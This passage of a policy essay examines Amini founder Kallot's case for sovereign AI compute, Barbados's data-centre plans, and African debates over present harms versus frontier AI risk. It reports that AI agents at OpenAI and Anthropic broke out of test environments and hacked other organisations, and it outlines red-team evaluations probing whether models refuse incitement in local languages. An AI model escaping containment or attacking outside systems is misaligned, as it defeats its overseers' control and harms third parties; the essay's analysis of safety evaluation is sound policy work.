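Kallot's remedies closely match Amini's sales pitch. The essay promotes one of Amini's models by name and calls for government initiatives that favour local computing power over global.

People with no commercial interest share much of Kallot's diagnosis. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Paris summit that power over AI "sits in the hands of a few", according to the United Nations text of the speech. Kallot's own commercial interest matters little for her claims about who owns compute, which independent data largely support, but it matters more for her claim that a small country should buy a data centre instead of renting capacity. She gives no cost comparison in either the essay or the keynote, and a finance ministry should get one from somebody else.

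### Pooling among rivals

Kallot's plan for shared infrastructure assumes that countries of the Global South want to share. So far the larger ones have mostly built for themselves. The World Economic Forum's *How the Global South is reimagining the future of AI* (2026) reports that India has a "common compute" pool of more than 34,000 publicly funded AI chips and that Mexico is developing a national supercomputer. India's pool is for Indian companies and researchers, not for neighbouring countries.

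Guyana, Trinidad and Tobago, and Barbados are each planning their own data centres, although the Caribbean ought to be an easier case because its countries are small and close together and many already cooperate. Guyana has an agreement with the American chip company Cerebras for a 100-megawatt centre, according to News Room's *Guyana inks new MOU for state of the art AI data centre* (2025). Trinidad and Tobago has several agreements. Fortune (2026) described plans there for centres of 300 and 150 megawatts, and Caribbean360's *Trinidad Is Betting on AI. The Caribbean Should Be Watching Closely* puts the combined proposals at up to 800 megawatts. Those agreements are non-binding, and the US government helped to arrange them. Barbados is planning a 15-megawatt project.

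Data sovereignty makes pooling harder. If Barbados stored its tax records in Guyana, Guyanese courts and politicians would have some power over them, which data sovereignty is meant to prevent. In its announcement with Foxconn and Bull, Amini promises that data will stay in the customer's country, and a company selling modular data centres can sell more if every country wants its own. Countries could still share less sensitive work. For example, several Caribbean governments could train a model together on published laws and school textbooks, and each could then run a copy in its own country alongside its private records.

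### Barbados and the risk of a new dependence

A government that hires a foreign start-up to escape foreign cloud companies may only be changing whom it depends on. Amini is foreign to Barbados whether it counts as Kenyan or American. It operates from Nairobi, but the World Economic Forum's *Amini* lists its headquarters as the United States. This may be because the company is registered there, since many African start-ups incorporate in America to attract investors. If so, American courts could have some reach over a company whose selling point is domestic control. Its hardware partners are Taiwanese and French, and the most advanced chips in the hardware would probably be American designs subject to US export rules.

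In Barbados, for example, Amini had been working with the technology ministry for more than two years by January 2026, Kallot said at the launch of a training programme there. Brathwaite (2026), in *Govt deepens digital sovereignty drive with AI partnership*, reported her promise that the country would end the project with its own computing resources, fully digitised government data, a first set of local applications and enough trained people to continue the work. The applications include an AI workspace for civil servants that draws on local data. Ten young Barbadians joined the training, which was to last 12 weeks.

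Two months later the government gave parliament details of a data centre at Greenland, in the north of the island. It will start with a 100-kilowatt system, enough for somewhat fewer than a hundred high-end AI chips, which could run small models for a civil service but could not train a model close to the frontier. The site is then supposed to grow to 15 megawatts. Roberts (2026), in *Minister unveils $188m plan to build “world-class” digital economy by 2030*, reported that the state would own the first five megawatts and open the other ten to private investors. The $188 million is the ministry's whole budget request, not the price of the data centre. Reid told parliament that the country's information should not be subject to "any other state's whims and fancies", but under this plan private investors could own two thirds of the capacity, and they might well be foreign.

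State ownership of the first part is better than renting, because no supplier can repossess the building or raise the rent. But ownership doesn't ensure that the state can operate what is inside. Reid said that until recently about 80% of the ministry's administrative energy had gone on routine maintenance, so it would start with little spare capacity. Ten people with 12 weeks of training could help digitise records, but they could hardly take over a data centre, a cloud platform and a set of AI models if Amini left.

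Much therefore depends on the contract. Barbados would be fairly safe if the ministry holds the administrator passwords and encryption keys, can keep using the software and models after the agreement ends, and can export its data in a format other suppliers can read. Without those rights, it could own the servers and still be unable to change supplier. Neither Brathwaite nor Roberts reports the terms.

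Because Amini is small, it is much more likely than Microsoft or Amazon to go out of business and leave its customers without support. But Barbados is also its showcase, and the government of a country of fewer than 300,000 people can probably get better terms from a small company that badly needs the reference than from a large one that would barely notice losing the account.

Some African governments try to limit this kind of risk by diversifying their partners and forming joint ventures, as *Negotiating Africa's Digital Partnerships amid Geopolitical Competition* found through interviews with ministers, executives and civil society groups. Barbados may be doing something similar. Reid said in January that the partnership with Amini would extend to data centres, but Roberts's account of the Greenland site in March does not mention the company. If the government uses different suppliers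 for the building and the software, it will have more work to make them fit together but will find either supplier easier to replace.

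## Present harms, frontier risk and the disagreement over priorities

Kallot thinks poorer countries have too little computing power, data and say over AI, and most of her remedies address that shortage. People focused on frontier risk worry mainly that companies are building powerful models faster than anyone can make them safe. Kallot has not ranked the two problems in her best-known statements, so any account of her priorities is partly inference.

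### Kallot's order of priorities

In the keynote transcript from Digital Watch, Kallot says she did not found Amini "to build artificial general intelligence or whatever that means". The term usually refers to AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. A few weeks earlier, she had told Barfield that emerging economies had a huge opportunity in applied AI "rather than fundamental research", which she saw as work for the US and Europe. Ma reported that in Riyadh that October, Kallot called AI "potentially one of the biggest equalizers that Africa has ever seen".

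The danger she names most often is being left out. In the keynote she says AI could erase centuries of knowledge, deepen the extraction that poorer countries have already suffered, or become "the most inclusive leap in history". None of these outcomes involves someone using a model to help make a weapon, or a model escaping human control.

Kallot makes no statement about catastrophic risk in the keynote, the AFP interview or Fortune's report from Riyadh. This is weak evidence of her views, since the keynote lasted about 14 minutes and the articles quote only parts of what she said. Her remark "or whatever that means" sounds like impatience with artificial general intelligence as a business goal, but someone can find the term vague and still worry about what the companies pursuing it will build. The AFP article also mentions a rush to build "sci-fi style artificial intelligence", but that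 phrase is Barfield's.

It's fair to say that Kallot puts exclusion first, but not that she dismisses frontier risk. The order matters because the two worries can lead to opposite advice. A government afraid of being left out will want to adopt AI quickly, while one afraid of dangerous models will want to test them first. Amini's customers could face this choice, since the company sells software that lets AI agents work across ministries.

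### African researchers who want both covered

Several African researchers reject the choice between present harms and frontier risk. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest statement of their position. It sorts the dangers to Africa into malicious use, malfunction and wider effects on society, with examples including altered audio clips in Kenya's 2022 election, voice-cloning fraud, biased medical tools and the loss of outsourced office jobs. Kallot objects that graduates get stuck in low-value digital work, while Segun, Adams and colleagues warn that AI could eliminate much of that kind of work.

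They also looked at what governments were doing. An international index covering 41 African countries found evidence of activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11. Data collection ended in November 2023, before the African Union adopted its continental AI strategy, so the position has probably improved. But some of the activity counted was slight. In Kenya, which scored highest, the government's contribution was a digital plan that called for a future AI strategy.

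Segun and colleagues propose five steps:

- base AI policy on human rights, with priority for the people most exposed to harm
- set up an African AI safety institute to test local models, study risks and obtain enough compute to evaluate frontier models
- teach the public, from schoolchildren to policymakers, how AI works and how it can mislead them
- build an early warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with tests in at least 25 African languages
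- hold an annual African Union forum on AI safety, with an initial mandate of at least ten years, which would also negotiate with technology companies on behalf of the whole continent

The institute is probably the most useful of these, although the plan does not include a budget for it. The early warning system is riskier. It would scan social media, messaging and radio for inflammatory content, and Segun and colleagues themselves note that many African leaders have a poor record of tolerating opposition. A government could easily use the system to find its critics. The plan also offers less on frontier risk than its scope suggests. Under "loss of control", it discusses armed drones, hijacked military systems and terrorist propaganda, but not models that resist human control.

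Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) address the most severe risks directly in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*. They count a harm as critical if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, causes hundreds of casualties within weeks, or costs a country 5% of its GDP.

They chose a percentage because the leading AI companies set their economic thresholds in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A loss of $200 billion would be about 6% of Britain's annual output but roughly one and a half times Kenya's. Under the 5% rule, the threshold would be about $180 billion for Britain, close to the companies' figure, and $6.5 billion for Kenya. A percentage seems clearly better than a single global sum, which would let an economic disaster in Kenya go uncounted.

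The researchers suggest finding such risks by working backwards from past disasters. An evaluator might start with an outbreak of ethnic violence in which rumours spread by radio and text message. The hazard is someone who wants to incite killing, the vulnerability is a shortage of fact-checkers in the local language, and the exposure is the number of people the messages reach. The evaluator then asks whether a frontier model could make the incitement effective enough to push the death toll past the threshold. If that is plausible, the evaluator asks the model for messages inciting violence in that language and checks whether it refuses.

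Where records are scarce, Ireri and colleagues recommend dividing the forecasting. AI specialists, who may be abroad, would estimate what models can do, and African health officials and conflict analysts would estimate what would happen next. For places with weak institutions, they suggest mapping who controls an AI system and how that control could fail. A lost internet connection, for example, could prevent a human supervisor from correcting an AI agent, so the agent should be designed to stop safely when it is offline.

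Two of Ireri and colleagues' conditions are very strict. The harm must be sudden, which rules out most of what Kallot describes, since languages and knowledge disappear slowly. It must also be a harm that would not have happened without frontier AI. Taken literally, this would exclude a war that kills 10,000 people without AI and 13,000 with it, because the death toll would have passed the threshold anyway. Ireri and colleagues deliberately exclude slow harms to concentrate scarce resources on the worst cases, and say that slow harms need other methods. They report no tests of their own, so it remains to be shown that testing under African conditions finds dangers that existing tests miss.

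### Orembo's case against the current safety agenda

*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) is about those slow harms. Orembo works at the policy institute Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy. She distinguishes model risks, which come from what a model can do, from deployment risks, which depend on who uses it and on the institutions around it. She uses the term "slow violence" for deployment harms such as credit scoring that shuts informal workers out of loans, or an automated welfare system that cuts people off without letting them appeal.

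Kallot thinks worries about deception, biological weapons and loss of control are legitimate. But she objects that safety institutes, the mostly government-run bodies that test frontier models, concentrate on these and seldom measure deployment risks. She also argues that many safety rules assume working courts, reliable electricity and a strong press. For example, a company's published safety report does little good in a country where nobody has the power to act on it.

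Orembo's best example comes from the UN's new scientific panel, which found that machines had mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides. A model could pass every test for weapons knowledge and still make that mistake. But the mistake is partly a fault in the model, so a test before release could catch it in any country. Many credit scoring and welfare systems, by contrast, don't use frontier models, and a financial regulator or a court may be better placed than a safety institute to deal with them. Her argument is therefore stronger as a case for testing in African languages than for widening the work of safety institutes to every harm from AI.

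### Why others put frontier risk first

Someone who puts frontier risk first can accept all of Orembo's examples and still disagree about priorities. A government can reform an unfair welfare system and compensate the people it harmed, although too late for some of them, but nobody can recall an engineered virus. A virus would also cross borders, as would an AI agent that copied itself between computers, so owning data centres would not protect a country. Safeguards take time to develop, so researchers need to start before the most dangerous models exist.

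This argument once rested mainly on thought experiments, but events in 2026 made part of it more concrete. That summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. By December, the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

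The incidents are strong evidence that leading companies cannot always contain their own agents and outsiders can suffer as a result. They are much weaker evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe, since hacking a few organisations is a long way from killing thousands of people. But if loss of control is a real danger, we would expect to see small failures of containment first.

### Whether frontier risk falls on Africa too

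Ireri and colleagues looked for uniquely African forms of misalignment, meaning a model's failure to do what people intend, and found none. Developers everywhere use similar training methods and model designs, so a model that learns to exploit a flawed target will do so "whether deployed in Lagos or London". African conditions could still reveal a hidden fault, for example if a model's safeguards work in English but fail in a language its developers barely tested.

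Slow adoption gives African countries some protection, because a clinic that doesn't use AI can't follow its bad advice. Kallot told Barfield that emerging economies could not adopt many of the "very fancy new systems" until they had more data. But slow adoption protects people only from AI used around them. It would not stop a virus made with AI elsewhere, and Ireri and colleagues point out that AI-written disinformation can spread by radio or word of mouth to people who are offline.

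The protection is also shrinking. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, so staff who come to depend on these tools could lose them during an emergency.

Frontier risk therefore falls on Africa too, and recovery would probably be harder there than in richer countries. This could strengthen Kallot's case, because if a few companies are taking risks on behalf of the whole world, people who own almost none of the result have good reason to demand a say in how much risk is acceptable. This is arguably a better argument for African influence over AI rules than the prospect of missing out on growth, but Kallot does not make it in the keynote or either interview.

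### Whether attention to frontier risk crowds out present harms

The claim that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms is partly testable. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with short introductions on one topic: AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits. A fourth group read none. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated either how capable AI was of causing various outcomes or how likely and how large in impact those outcomes would be.

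Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people in every group considered more likely than a catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was larger.

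This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, but all the participants lived in the United States or Britain, and they answered after reading only a few headlines. They could also rate both dangers as serious, whereas a ministry cannot spend the same money on both. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

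The public shows little sign of being fixated on catastrophe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, in which existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. If frontier risk crowds out other concerns, it probably does so in governments, foundations and research institutes.

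In those institutions the effect could run in either direction. Worry about frontier models led to the first safety institutes, and Segun and colleagues note that Kenya joined their international network. Without that worry, governments might well have created no institutes at all, rather than similar ones to study welfare systems. But an African ministry with two or three AI specialists is much less able than the British government to take on a new subject without dropping an old one. Crowding out is therefore most plausible in such countries, which the experiments did not cover.

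*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a 2024 article, accepts that existential risk deserves some attention but questions treating it as the most important danger. It quotes an earlier complaint by one of its authors about "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". The survey experiments can't settle this disagreement, which is about values and how likely a catastrophe is.

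Some work addresses both present harms and frontier risk. Testing a model in Hausa or Oromo could reveal that it mistranslates the name of a medicine and that it gives weapons advice it would refuse to give in English. A small team that has to choose between them should probably start with tests like these.

### What countries without frontier developers can do

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can investigate AI companies that sell in Europe and fine them up to 3% of their yearly sales. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether the summer's breaches had affected any organisations in the EU. An African government would have good reason to ask the same about its own organisations, but its smaller market would give it much less power to insist on an answer.

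Even Europe may have too little power over AI testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies to the agents' escape, because it happened during testing and the Act exempts research. African governments would have even less power. They can refuse to buy an unsafe model, but that gives them little control over what happens in a laboratory before the model goes on sale. They could, preferably as a group, make prompt notice of serious incidents a condition of government contracts.

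Independent testing is more within their reach. Safety institutes see unreleased models only because companies agree to it, and a new African institute might not get the same access. Released models are easier to test. Ireri and colleagues put the cost of using the leading ones at $10 or more per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process). At $10, a test using 50 million tokens would cost $500, so their estimate of $6,000 a month assumes either higher prices or about a dozen tests of that size. Either sum could seriously hinder a small African research group, but not a government.

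Researchers can also download open models and run them without the developer's permission. According to Ireri and colleagues, a machine that can run a mid-sized model costs roughly $4,500 to $9,000, while the largest models need equipment costing $40,000 to $300,000 or more. Local data centres of the kind Kallot wants could run models for researchers to check, although she proposes the centres for building AI, not for checking it. Kallot favours open-source development, but Segun and colleagues warn that extremist groups could use open models to hide their identities from investigators.

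African test results would affect frontier risk only if developers acted on them. A company might ignore a general complaint about missing languages, but a published list of Swahili prompts that make its model explain how to spread a disease would be harder to ignore.

Governments can also limit the damage without the companies' cooperation. They can keep paper procedures and backup power in hospitals, improve disease monitoring, and require AI agents in public services to stop safely when the connection fails. These measures would reduce the number of people harmed if a frontier model caused a disaster, though they would not make the model itself less dangerous. Most would be worth taking even if no such disaster occurred.
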